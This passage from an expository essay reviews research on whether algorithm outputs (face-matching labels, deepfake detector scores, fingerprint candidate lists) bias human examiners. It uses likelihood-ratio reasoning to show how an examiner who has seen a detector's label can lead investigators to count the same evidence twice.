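Anchoring is the tendency of a value seen first to pull a later estimate toward it, even when the value carries no information. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) describes the best-known demonstration, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974. People watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 10 typically answered 25, and those who saw 65 typically answered 45. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

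One explanation is insufficient adjustment. People start from 65, notice that it is too high and move down until they reach a number that seems plausible. Many numbers seem plausible, so people who start too high stop near the top of that range and people who start too low stop near the bottom. An examiner who starts from a score of 90% might lower it because the shadows look natural and stop at 70%, but would have stopped at 35% after starting from 10%.

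The other explanation is selective attention. According to *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, people who compare a quantity with an anchor look for information compatible with it. An examiner who wonders whether an image could be 90% likely to be fake would look for flaws such as a blurred hairline, and might overlook a correct reflection.

Neither explanation is well established. If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no such effect in four experiments with 898 people, and they think earlier work refuted the selective explanation. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*. They tracked the eyes of 97 people at a Chinese university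 as they estimated prices. The eyes of those who had an anchor made more and larger jumps, and they looked at the relevant material for about 9.8 seconds, compared with 11.8 seconds for the others. Yu and colleagues infer that the anchor guided the search. But the selective explanation is about which details people look at, and total looking time doesn't measure that.

Anchors in that experiment did not reliably change estimates of the price of toilet paper, probably because people knew roughly what it costs. If the same holds for media, a score should anchor examiners most when they are unsure about the file itself.

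Röseler and colleagues also report an experiment in which participants glimpsed a grid of letters and chose which of two numbers was the count of the letter "b". A hint such as "more than 15" did not reliably draw them towards the number closer to the hint, though with only 60 participants the experiment could have missed a modest effect. People judging faces as "same or different" or media as "real or fake" also choose between two answers, whereas in the classic demonstrations of anchoring they estimated a number, so one can't assume that anchoring carries over.

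### Automation bias, confirmation bias and learning

An examiner who raises an estimate after seeing an algorithm's score of 90 is anchoring if seeing 90 on a raffle ticket would have raised it just as much. Automation bias is giving the score more weight than its reliability warrants because software produced it. An examiner who gives the score only the weight its record justifies is learning from a reliable source, even when the score turns out to be wrong.

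Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence so that it fits an existing belief, which need not come from a number or a machine. Casu, Guarnera and colleagues (2023) describe a possible case in *GenAI Mirage*. A technical consultant in a murder case had to determine whether a car in surveillance footage carried a passenger, and reported a face in what Casu and colleagues consider a reflection. They showed selected frames to 15 students without context. The students gave 165 answers and confidently identified a face in only two. They saw much less of the footage than the consultant did, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

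These categories overlap. If an anchor works by drawing attention to evidence that fits it, the result is a kind of confirmation bias. Casu and colleagues also define anchoring more loosely, as giving undue weight to the first piece of evidence. By that definition, an examiner who overrates a detector and sees its score first would show both anchoring and automation bias, and no experiment could separate the two.

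### What the weight of advice leaves open

Fu and Hanaki measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. An examiner who puts the probability of a fake at 40%, sees a detector's 90% and moves to 65% has given the detector a weight of (65 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.5. Whether 65% is too high depends on the score's likelihood ratio, which is the score's frequency among fakes divided by its frequency among authentic files. The first estimate of 40% corresponds to odds of 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds the examiner should end with, provided that the detector hasn't merely picked up what the examiner had already noticed.

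| Likelihood ratio of the score | Correct final estimate | The examiner's 65% is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (worthless) | 40% | much too high |
| 2.8 | 65% | right |
| 9 | 86% | much too low |

A score of 90% from a well-calibrated detector tested on equal numbers of fakes and authentic files would have a likelihood ratio of 9. So the same weight of 0.5 can reflect pure bias, perfect judgment or stubbornness.

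A weight above 1 is not necessarily a mistake either. If the examiner had started at 80% and the score had a likelihood ratio of 9, the correct final estimate would be about 97%, higher than both the first estimate and the advice of 90%, and the weight would be 1.7. If the examiner had started at 90%, the same as the advice, the formula would divide by zero. Fu and Hanaki had to leave out 116 of the 2,610 estimates in their main experiment for this reason. An average weight can also mislead, because it is 0.5 both when everyone moves halfway to the advice and when half the group copies it and half ignores it.

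It is hard to tell anchoring from sensible use of advice by the weight alone. A difference of 55 points on the wheel of fortune moved estimates by 20, a weight of about 0.36 for a number that should have been ignored. Fu and Hanaki's students gave almost the same weight, 0.33, to fellow students' estimates, which were worth considering. People more often err by giving advice too little weight. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, calls the tendency to favor one's own opinion over advice one of the most robust findings in the field.

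A shift in someone's estimate is therefore evidence of anchoring only if it has the features expected of anchoring. The tests are whether a value still shifts estimates when people know it is worthless, whether the shift is unaffected by the source's reliability, whether it persists when people are told to disregard the value, and whether it differs when people see the value before rather than after making a first judgment. For face matching, all the evidence comes from lay participants.

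### A value that people know is worthless

Howard and colleagues' labels were right half the time, no better than chance, yet they still shifted the volunteers' criterion. But the volunteers couldn't have known at the start that the labels were worthless, and someone who reads that a computer has already compared two faces has good reason to think the result is informative.

Collins raises this objection to an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told the workers that an AI model was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match. They then reversed some of the model's predictions, so that it was right on only 58% of the test cases. Workers often followed the reversed predictions, which Rastogi and colleagues called anchoring bias. Collins replies that the workers had good reason to believe the 85%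 figure and could have avoided the errors only by ignoring an adviser that seemed reliable. In a second experiment, the AI's help lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong and raised it when the AI was right, as one would expect from people who take advice seriously.

This is a good objection, and it applies to most of the face studies, including Stewart and Kukucka's, where participants had reason to think the arbitrary scores were informative.

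Carragher and Hancock came closest to a proper test of anchoring when they told participants that the labels were right on only 54.8% of pairs. Average accuracy barely changed. This is evidence against a strong, automatic pull towards the labels but not against a moderate one, because the effects of right and wrong labels almost cancel out when they are nearly equally common. To detect a moderate pull, an experimenter would have to tell everyone that a coin toss had chosen the labels, then show each pair labelled "same" to some people and "different" to others. People drift towards advice on numerical estimates even when experimenters have introduced it as useless, so this experiment might find a pull in face matching too.

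### A source that people know is unreliable

Sensible users follow good labels much more than poor ones. Signal detection theory even gives the right amount. If half of the pairs show the same person and the label's errors are unrelated to the difficulty of the faces, the most accurate strategy is to move the criterion in the label's direction by

best shift = ln(likelihood ratio of the label) / d′

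Carragher and Hancock's good algorithm was right on 92.9% of pairs, so its likelihood ratio is 0.929 / 0.071, or about 13. A person with a d′ of 1.6 should then shift by 1.6. For the algorithm that was right on 54.8%, the ratio is only 1.2 and the best shift is 0.12. Participants' gain with the good algorithm corresponds to a shift of about 0.36, less than a quarter of the best shift. If they also shifted by 0.36 with the poor algorithm, they shifted three times as far as they should have, but we can't tell from the averages whether they did.

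By this calculation, a person who used the good labels in the best possible way would be right on about 94% of all pairs but on only 21% of the wrongly labeled ones. This ideal user would follow wrong labels more often than Carragher and Hancock's participants did, so following a wrong label doesn't prove bias. An organisation that employs reviewers to catch the software's errors may still dislike this outcome, but it would result from the reviewers trying to get as many pairs right as possible, not from a flaw in their reasoning.

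Some results suggest that people pay too little attention to reliability. In Barragan and colleagues' second study, labels on masked faces shifted the criterion only about one and a half times as far when participants had read that the algorithm was 95% accurate as when they had read 65%. Participants who took those figures at face value should have shifted almost five times as far for the algorithm described as more accurate, since ln(0.95/0.05) is 2.94 and ln(0.65/0.35) is 0.62. Perhaps they didn't believe the figures, or noticed that the labels were right only half the time. In Kokje and colleagues' study of design factors, describing the same software as 95% or 70% accurate also made no clear difference, but those participants could watch the software perform, and it did equally well under both descriptions.

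Howard and colleagues' volunteers followed labels from a computer and from a person equally, although more of them distrusted people. This is weaker evidence for anchoring than it looks, because similar shares said they trusted each source, 56% for computers and 53% for other people. If the volunteers thought the two about equally reliable, it was sensible to follow them equally.

In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, an experiment with 160 people in the United States, those who trusted the software gained more from its help than those who did not. If the software's output had acted only as an anchor, it would have swayed both groups equally.

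### An instruction to ignore the value

The best evidence for anchoring in face matching comes from Fysh and Bindemann's first experiment, where students leaned towards labels they had been told to ignore. Their criterion shifted less than half as far as that of students who were free to use the labels, so the instruction seems to have removed more than half of the labels' influence.

The remaining effect may not be anchoring. The students knew that most labels were right, so those who wanted to answer correctly had a motive to peek at them. The labels were also the words that the students had to choose between, and reading "same" may make that answer come to mind faster. If students knew the labels were chosen at random, they would no longer have that motive to peek, but the words could still influence their answers.

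Naser and colleagues' evidence is weaker. Their participants did slightly worse with similarity percentages than without them, and advice to ignore the percentages hardly helped. We would expect this if people could not disregard the numbers, but the differences could be due to chance.

### Before or after a first judgment

A person who weighs two pieces of evidence correctly reaches the same conclusion whichever comes first, because multiplying the odds by two likelihood ratios gives the same product in either order. If a label influences people more when they see it before forming a view, they are not weighing the evidence correctly.

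Kokje and colleagues' 86 participants worked in both orders. When the labels stood beside the faces from the start, they accepted about 28% of the wrong ones. When they answered first, 26% of their answers to such pairs were already wrong, and they then gave up 16% of their correct answers after the software contradicted them:

26% + 0.16 × 74% ≈ 38%

Participants ended up agreeing with the software's errors more often when they had answered first, which is the opposite of what anchoring predicts. The comparison is rough because few of the software's labels were wrong. Also, in the answer-first part, the label appeared only when it disagreed with the participant's answer, so its appearance alone may have served as a warning.

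Mueller and colleagues showed people scores after they had given a first answer. These scores also had a strong influence, and higher scores moved people further. Both results show that an output can sway people who have already formed their own view, but they don't rule out anchoring when the output comes first.

Even the expected result would be hard to interpret. If people who judged before seeing the label moved less toward it, they might have clung to their own answer, or the label might have anchored those who saw it first. Treffenstädt mentions an older theory that a person's first estimate acts as an anchor. Later studies gave more support to other explanations, such as that people know the grounds for their own opinion better than those for the advice, or that they overrate their own judgment.

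### Tests with detector scores

The evidence on judgments of media authenticity is thinner and again comes from lay participants. Pearson and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, gave people verdicts that were wrong half the time, but presented them as real guidance. They also used labels, so their results can't show how a number affects people's judgments.

Several experiments varied the reliability of the source. Zhou and colleagues' labels had about the same influence whether the detector supposedly raised false alarms on 3% or 30% of real images, at least among participants who hadn't read about the harms of deepfakes. Boyd and colleagues' participants, however, agreed more often with more accurate labels. Fu and Hanaki's experiment on news text comes closest to testing this with scores. Its participants gave ChatGPT's percentage estimates much more weight than equally good ones from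 fellow students. If the estimates were acting as anchors, their source should not have mattered so much.

The students' slider responses in that experiment also favor advice-taking over anchoring as the explanation. The slider showed the advice as a colored mark, and their answers moved towards it. When Röseler and colleagues marked an anchor on a slider for guessing the distances between cities, people's answers moved away from it. Raising the anchor by 100 km lowered their estimates by about 56 km. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but a mark on a slider evidently doesn't attract answers by itself.

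Neither Groh and colleagues nor Fu and Hanaki told participants to disregard the algorithm's score, and both always showed it after participants had made a first judgment. Two later works, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) and *Beyond AI advice* (2026), draw on Groh and colleagues' deepfake data, so they can't show what happens when people see the score first.

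The idea that a detector score acts as an anchor is a hypothesis with some indirect support. The score is a number on the same scale as the examiner's own estimate. Anchors of that kind strongly affect people who are unsure, and many viewers are very unsure about deepfakes. But the shifts researchers have observed with detectors could also come from people taking a detector seriously, with good reason or too readily. An experiment could separate these possibilities by showing examiners a percentage they know to be random, either before or after their first judgment, and comparing its effect with that of a real score.

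## When the score and the examiner's opinion are not two pieces of evidence

An insurance investigator is checking a customer's video. A deepfake detector labels it "fake", and an examiner's report also concludes that it is fake. How much stronger the two findings are together than either alone depends on whether the examiner had seen the detector's label. If the examiner used the label, even sensibly, an investigator who treats the findings as separate evidence counts the label twice.

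### Two findings about one file

Suppose the video is equally likely to be fake or authentic before anyone tests it. The detector labels 90% of fakes and 10% of authentic files "fake", so that label has a likelihood ratio of 9. An examiner who hasn't seen the label says "fake" for 80% of fakes and 20% of authentic files, a ratio of 4. If both call the video fake and the two findings are conditionally independent, the investigator can multiply the ratios to get odds of 36 to 1 that the video is fake.

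The detector's result and the examiner's opinion are conditionally independent if, once we know whether a file is fake, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Among fakes, the examiner must be just as likely to say "fake" whether or not the detector did, and the same must hold among authentic files. In a mixed set of files, the two will still agree more often than chance because both are usually right, so frequent agreement doesn't prove that the examiner copied the detector.

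An examiner who merely repeats the label adds no evidence, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. Between these extremes is an examiner who studies the file but needs less evidence to say "fake" after seeing that label, like the lay participants whose criterion moved towards the label in face matching. Suppose this examiner, after seeing the label "fake", says "fake" for 90% of fakes and 40% of authentic files. The ratio is 2.25, so the odds become 9 × 2.25, or 20.25 to 1.

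The table applies these rates to 1,000 fakes and 1,000 authentic files. The detector flags 900 of the fakes and 100 of the authentic files as fake.

| The examiner | Fakes that both call fake | Authentic files that both call fake | Odds of a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| works without the label | 720 | 20 | 36 to 1 |
| studies the file with the label in view | 810 | 40 | 20.25 to 1 |
| repeats the label | 900 | 100 | 9 to 1 |

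An investigator who assumes the first row applies when the third does will put the chance that the video is authentic below 3%, when it is 10%.

All three rows follow from one rule, in which H is a hypothesis such as "the file is fake" and the upright bar means "given":

P(score, opinion | H) = P(score | H) × P(opinion | score, H)

The investigator calculates this once assuming the item is fake and once assuming it is authentic, then divides the first result by the second. The rule holds whether or not the findings are independent. If they are independent, the investigator can simplify it by dropping the score from the last term and using the rates of an examiner who worked alone.

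### A more accurate opinion that adds less

The examiner who sees the label may well be the more accurate one. Suppose that, when the label reads "authentic", this examiner says "fake" for 60% of fakes and 10% of authentic files. Over all files, the examiner then says "fake" for:

Fakes: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%

Authentic files: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%

Accuracy has risen from 80% to 87%, and a "fake" opinion taken alone now has a ratio of 6.7 instead of 4. But the improvement comes from the label, which the investigator already has. Multiplying 9 by 6.7 gives odds of about 60 to 1, three times the correct figure.

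In *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, Thompson (2011) describes the criminalist's paradox, in which experts who use other evidence in the case may be right more often yet make the legal system more likely to go wrong. In his example, a fingerprint examiner can't decide whether a smudged print matches the suspect's, then learns that the suspect has confessed to touching the object and reports a match. Since most confessions are true, the match is probably correct. But the jury also hears about the confession, and so counts it twice. If the confession raises the examiner's chance of matching prints from different people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the reported match loses about 90% of its value as evidence.

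Thompson also describes a real case in which two pieces of evidence influenced each other. A Texas court convicted Josiah Sutton of rape after the victim identified him and a DNA analyst reported that he could not be excluded as a source of the sample. The analyst knew about the identification before doing the test, and the victim knew about the DNA result when she testified. Later DNA testing cleared Sutton. An algorithm's score can influence an examiner's opinion, but the opinion doesn't normally change the score. That one-way influence is still enough to make the evidence look stronger than it is.

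Other evidence can influence face comparisons in the same way. In the second task of *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, 148 lay participants compared a robber's face with three candidates. The experimenters randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time of the robbery and one as a military veteran. Participants rated the candidate with the criminal past as most like the robber and chose that candidate most often. A detective who treats the resemblance and the record as two separate grounds for suspicion counts the record twice. This result is better evidence of bias than the study's result for similarity scores, because the position of the faces on the page can't explain it.

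Seeing the detector's label makes an examiner's agreement weaker evidence but their disagreement stronger evidence. When the detector says "fake", an examiner who worked alone is four times as likely to say "authentic" of an authentic file as of a fake (80% against 20%). An examiner who saw the label is six times as likely (60% against 10%), because it takes more to convince them to contradict it. But they also correct fewer of the detector's mistakes. Of the 100 authentic files that the detector wrongly labeled, the examiner who worked alone correctly calls 80 authentic, and the one who saw the label only 60.

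### Testing examiners with scores in view

Nobody can work out the 90% and 40% in this example by testing the detector and the examiner separately. If examiners see the detector's scores on the job, the laboratory has to test their accuracy with the scores visible and report the results separately for each label or range of scores. The overall rates of 87% and 13% aren't enough, since using them led to the mistaken 60 to 1.

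For faces, Howard and colleagues' experiment with lay volunteers comes close to providing such figures. Based on the experiment's rates, a "same" answer has a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 when volunteers saw no label and 2.9 when they saw the label "same". However, those labels were random, unlike a real algorithm's mistakes.

The loss may be larger for careful professionals. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, fitted a signal detection model to the results of a large accuracy test of fingerprint examiners. At the threshold they used in the test, a reported match had a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation would cut this to about 250, and lowering it by a full standard deviation would cut it to about 39. By the same kind of calculation, a shift of a quarter of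 a standard deviation would reduce the ratio of 3.7 for Howard and colleagues' volunteers by only about a fifth. The fingerprint examiners' ratio would fall more sharply because they make so few false matches that a small number of extra ones would multiply the total.

Thompson concludes that error rates from such tests may not hold in casework, where examiners know more about the case and may set their thresholds differently without noticing. The same argument applies to examiners who are tested without algorithm scores but use them in casework. One remedy is to mix samples with known answers into ordinary casework, so that examiners don't know when they are being tested. The American Association for the Advancement of Science recommended this for fingerprints.

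To learn how often an examiner goes along with a detector's false alarms, a laboratory would need to run many authentic files through the detector to find enough that it labels "fake". A detector that mislabels 10% of authentic files yields 100 of them from every 1,000, but one that mislabels 1% yields only ten. The laboratory could deliberately collect mislabeled files, but a test full of the detector's mistakes might teach examiners to distrust it more than they do at work.

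### One combined conclusion

The score is not double counted if the examiner's report gives a single conclusion that already includes it. If the examiner reports odds of 20.25 to 1 from the label and the file together, and the investigator uses only that figure, each piece of evidence counts once. But if someone also presents the score separately, or describes the opinion as independent confirmation of it, the investigator may multiply by 9 again and arrive at 182 to 1.

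Whether an expert should combine evidence depends partly on who makes the final decision. In his earlier article, Thompson compares a physician, who makes the diagnosis and should consider everything, with a specialist who interprets a scan for the physician. He cites a study in which specialists reading heart scans gave many more false positives when they knew the patient's history and symptoms. By this reasoning, an officer who decides whether to issue a passport is like the physician and has good reason to use a similarity score, while a forensic examiner who reports to a court is more like the specialist.

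Some forensic scientists argue that context is worth having if it makes examiners more accurate. Thompson tested this with a simple model of a legal system in which verdicts depend on one eyewitness and one forensic examiner. Lowering the examiner's threshold for a match from 3 to 2 standard deviations, along with the threshold for an exclusion, raised the share of guilty people convicted from 62% to 74% and the share of innocent people convicted from 1.6% to 6.3%. If 90% of suspects were guilty, the change did more good than harm, even when a false conviction was counted as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. If 10% were guilty, it did much more harm than good. A candidate list is closer to the second case, since usually at most one person on a list of 50 is the right one. Thompson adds that examiners seldom know how strong the rest of the case is, so they have little basis for adjusting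 their thresholds to it.

He advises examiners to use only task-relevant information, which he defines with a test from the US National Commission on Forensic Science. Information is task-relevant if it changes how probable the observed evidence would be under at least one of the hypotheses. The fact that a fingerprint came from a curved surface is task-relevant, because the curve can distort the print. A confession is not, because two prints from the same finger look equally alike whether or not the suspect confessed.

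An algorithm's score is an awkward case for this test. Software computes it from the same photographs the examiner compares. A high score makes it more probable that two photographs look alike, even if we already know they show different people. So the score passes the test, although the court may also receive it.

*The relevance principle from a causal perspective* (Gebharter and Sikorski, 2026) examines six ways in which extra information can be connected to the evidence. In one of them, the information is an effect of the evidence. Gebharter and Sikorski struggled to find a realistic example, but an algorithm's score seems to be one. They show that in this case the Commission's test allows the expert to use the information, and that a court that treats the information as independent of the expert's conclusion will count it twice.

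Gebharter and Sikorski offer two remedies. The safer one is to forbid experts to use anything the court will also receive. Because this can make an expert less accurate, they prefer to teach judges and jurors, perhaps in a crash course, how one piece of evidence gives rise to another. A court that understood this would disregard the score once it had the expert's conclusion.

The second remedy asks more of the court than they acknowledge, because their analysis treats the expert's conclusion as certain. The score would add nothing if the court knew for certain that a file was fake, but the court has only a fallible opinion, so what the score adds depends on how the examiner used it. If the examiner saw the label and ignored it, the court should still count the label's full ratio of 9. If the examiner only repeated it, the court should count only one of the two findings. The examiner has to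 state in the report which of these happened, because jurors can't learn that from a crash course.

### Separate judgments with shared errors

Even if the examiner never sees the score, the two judgments can be dependent because they are based on the same file. Heavy compression, for example, can make an authentic video look odd to an examiner and also raise a detector's score. Suppose an examiner who never sees the detector's label says "fake" for 20% of authentic files overall, but for 40% of those the detector wrongly labels "fake". If the examiner still catches 80% of the fakes, the likelihood ratio for the examiner's "fake" opinion after a "fake" label falls from 4 to 2. The odds that the file is fake are then 18 to 1 instead of 36 to 1, slightly worse than with the examiner who saw the label.

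There is direct evidence that people and software tend to make mistakes on the same face pairs. In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo had lay participants judge 543 pairs without any software output. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged their answers. Two face recognition networks had judged the same pairs, and their averaged scores were wrong on 363 of them. People made more mistakes on the pairs that the software got wrong, and more still on those that both networks got wrong.

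The overlap was mostly on pairs that showed the same person. The software wrongly accepted 126 pairs of different people, and the averaged human answer was also wrong on only about six of them (4.8%). People were less sure about the 126 pairs, though, often answering "probably not" where they would otherwise have said "no".

The lay volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' study did worse with high-scoring pairs of strangers, but they answered individually. Averaging three answers hides many individual mistakes, so a single reviewer would probably have done worse than 4.8%. The two networks were also fairly weak, with a joint accuracy of about 93.5%. A better algorithm's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

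With deepfakes, how much people's and detectors' errors overlap seems to depend on what makes the video difficult. In Postiglione and colleagues' study of lay people and detectors, both made more mistakes when the face filled less of the picture. On one collection of videos, people's accuracy rose from about 67% for the smallest faces to 87% for the largest, and the detectors' from 61% to 69%. On the other collection, exaggerated facial expressions made people less accurate but made the detectors' combined verdict more accurate.

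Detectors also share errors with one another. On that second collection, the 95 detectors were right 53.7% of the time on average, and combining all their scores raised this only to 60.7%. If they had made their mistakes independently, and equally often on real and fake videos, a simple majority vote would have been right about 76% of the time. The researchers had trained 32 designs on the same three sets of examples, so we would expect the detectors to have common weaknesses. An examiner who runs a file through five detectors and gets five "fake" labels may have little more evidence than one label provides.

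### Combining judgments by formula

If two judges make different errors and neither sees the other's answer, a formula can combine their judgments, a method called fusion. The best-known test with professionals is *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* by Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), which found that combining one forensic face examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's gave more accurate results than combining two examiners' ratings. Algorithms have improved so much since then that the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that a second opinion can be more useful when it comes from a different kind of judge.

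Postiglione and colleagues tried fusion on deepfakes. They became interested in ordinary footage in early 2025, when a US judge asked them to make a deepfake of him chopping wood and the detectors they tried could not classify the fakes correctly. The team then collected videos that people had recorded at home on their own devices, made deepfakes from them, and compared this collection with a standard one based on YouTube videos. For each collection, 100 lay participants judged 60 videos apiece.

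The researchers averaged the people's ratings of a video, giving more weight to people who had done well on other videos. They averaged the detectors' scores the same way, then took the midpoint of the two averages.

| Who judged | Accuracy on YouTube videos | Accuracy on home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One detector, on average | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
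| Detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Fusion raised the people's combined accuracy by five points on the YouTube videos but did not improve it on the home videos, where the detectors had little to contribute. It did no real harm there either, probably because the detectors' averaged scores were seldom extreme. Those scores were wrong on 39% of the home videos but were off by more than 0.7 on fewer than 1%.

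The detectors' accuracy varied widely on the YouTube videos, so a careful laboratory would choose one that does better on them than the averages suggest. On the home videos, nearly all the detectors were close to guessing. The table is also a poor guide to how a single examiner would do with a single detector, because "people combined" means about six people per video.

A formula could give more weight to whichever judge is more confident, but this would work better for people than for detectors. On the home videos, people's average confidence, on a scale from 0.5 to 1, was 0.90 when they were right and 0.77 when they were wrong. The detectors' averages were 0.82 and 0.80, so their confidence was almost useless for spotting mistakes.

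Postiglione and colleagues also report that people's and detectors' largest errors were statistically independent, because no video produced an error above 0.7 in both the people's combined verdict and the detectors' combined verdict. But there were few errors that large. On the YouTube videos, people made 19 and the detectors made one; on the home videos, people made eight and the detectors made seven. With numbers that small, one would expect no overlap even if the errors were somewhat related. On the home videos, all eight human errors were fakes judged real, and all seven detector errors were authentic videos judged fake. Conditional independence has to be checked separately for fakes and authentic videos, and neither group of home videos had large errors from both people and detectors to compare.

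Other detectors err in the opposite direction. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) gave 150 real and deepfake images to three publicly available classifiers and to one investigator who did not know which were which. The classifiers rarely labeled a real image fake but missed many deepfakes, including every one from HeyGen, an AI video service. The investigator outscored all three, and most disagreements were over fakes that the investigator caught and a classifier labeled real. Because the study tested only one investigator, the result may reflect that person's skill more than the skill of investigators in general.

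Rettinger and colleagues recommend using several tools and escalating any case in which the human and the software disagree. Escalation can catch a mistake that only one of them makes, but not a fake that both miss. In the invented example, the detector misses 100 of 1,000 fakes. An examiner who works alone and makes unrelated mistakes also misses 20 of those 100, and one who sees the label "authentic" beside them misses 40. If the examiner works alone but tends to miss the same fakes as the detector, the number missed by both could be higher still.

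## Evidence from working examiners and investigations

Almost all participants in the experiments described so far were laypeople. An algorithm's output might influence forensic examiners less, because they have training, colleagues who check their work and careers that a mistake can damage, but few studies have tested this. Most studies of professionals measure how often they are right, not how much an algorithm's output changes their judgments.

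Suppose a novice has a d′ of 1 and an expert has a d′ of 3. Without a label, neither favours "same" or "different", and the label "same" lowers each person's criterion by 0.25.

| | Strangers wrongly matched without the label | Strangers wrongly matched with the label "same" |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 31% | 40% |
| Expert | 7% | 11% |

The label sways both people equally, but it leads the novice to make nine more errors per hundred pairs of strangers and the expert only four more. Counting the extra errors therefore makes the expert look more resistant, even though the expert's false matches rise by more than half and the novice's by less than a third.

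### Fingerprint lists in a changed order

The best evidence on working examiners comes from fingerprints. Police laboratories search for a crime scene print with an automated fingerprint identification system, which returns a ranked list of the most similar prints on file, much as a face search returns a candidate list. An examiner then decides whether any match. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017) notes in its review of fingerprint evidence that these systems are not designed to determine whether two prints came from the same finger.

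Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, gave altered lists to 23 fingerprint examiners as part of their normal casework. Each examiner received 160 lists of 15 prints, for a total of 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons. When a list contained the matching print, the researchers moved it to the very top, near the top, near the bottom or to the very bottom.

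Examiners spent more time on the first print in the list. They were also more likely to report a false match with a print at the top, and they made this error even when the correct print was further down. The position of the correct print also affected how often they missed it, either by wrongly excluding it or by calling the comparison inconclusive. Position mattered most when examiners compared the prints quickly. The scores of the matching prints had no effect.

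This study is the closest anyone has come to testing how search output affects practising examiners. The examiners did their normal work with their usual tools, and the researchers knew the right answers. The researchers changed the output but not the prints, so a difference between positions in the output can't come from some prints being harder than others.

The study tested only the effect of rank, and nobody told the examiners that a print was "the same". Stewart and Kukucka describe the result as automation bias, but people working down a list may tire or lose interest before the end, whoever arranged it. Their experiment with arbitrary scores has the same weakness. To separate trust in the software from the effect of order, a researcher would have to tell some examiners that the list was shuffled and see whether they still favored the top print.

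Favoring the top print is also sensible up to a point. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, warn that if 95% of successful searches have the right print in first place, examiners may pay less attention to the lower ones or skip them. If the other 5% are spread evenly over the remaining 14 places, the right print, when it is on the list, is about 266 times as likely to be in first place as in any particular lower place. An examiner with limited time should therefore look hardest at the first print. But its rank does not justify accepting weaker evidence that it matches, at least for an examiner who will report the match to a court as a finding about the prints alone.

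Missed matches may matter more in practice than false matches. In a large FBI test that Gibb and Riemen cite, fingerprint examiners had a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 7.5%, and the Dutch national police see similar rates in their own work. A laboratory usually learns of a false match when someone contests it. If an examiner overlooks the right print in twelfth place on the candidate list, the search ends without a result and the error probably goes unnoticed.

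### Passport staff and facial examiners

No comparable experiment has changed the order in which facial examiners see faces. In the best-known study of professionals with candidate lists, published in 2015, White and colleagues used real passport photographs and the software with which the Australian passport office searched for people applying under a second name. For each applicant, the software picked the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the applicant. They then shuffled the eight faces.

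Thirty-six students took the test first, with no time limit on each list. They were right on 45% of lists for adult applicants, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. The often-quoted finding that users get more than half of adult faces wrong comes from these students. The researchers then gave a shorter version to passport staff at work, mixing the three age groups and allowing 18 seconds per list.

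| Participants | Number | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review candidate lists among other checks | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Answering "not on the list" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the review staff scored. That strategy would never have caught a fraud, so the comparison is unfair to the staff, but it shows how poor their overall accuracy was. Passport officers who use the software check an average of about 60 lists a day. Years in the job made no measurable difference for either the review staff or the examiners.

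The examiners missed the right face as often as everybody else, but when it was on the list they chose a wrong face about 20 percentage points less often. They were also better at rejecting lists that did not contain it. White and colleagues suggest that the examiners' expertise may lie in noticing differences between faces. That is the skill a reviewer most needs when software has selected the faces for their similarity.

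With only seven examiners, the margin of error on their 69.1% is about 16 points either way, but their advantage over the review staff is still too large to be due to chance. The 18-second limit may have reduced that advantage, since it allowed little more than two seconds per candidate, and earlier work had found that examiners' advantage is greatest when they have longer to look. It is also greatest with good photographs, so it may shrink on stills from security cameras. Stewart and Kukucka report that, in later research, professional facial examiners still average around 30% errors on simulated searches, with large differences between individuals.

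The source of the examiners' advantage is unclear. The passport office did not formally select them for ability, but people who are good at comparing faces may stay in the job longer. The examiners also worked alongside other specialists, discussed cases and heard about their mistakes. Other studies have found that feedback and working in groups help. White and colleagues note that some recommended training methods did not improve accuracy in tests. They propose choosing staff by testing them, which would work whatever the source of the skill.

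None of this shows whether an algorithm's verdict sways examiners, because the participants saw no scores or labels and the shuffled order carried no information. The software influenced them only by choosing which faces they saw. That influence was large, with errors far more common than in older experiments where people had picked the lookalikes from small collections. The 2018 comparison by Phillips, Yates and colleagues has the same limit, because its forensic examiners judged without the algorithms' output.

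### Whether expertise protects against suggestion

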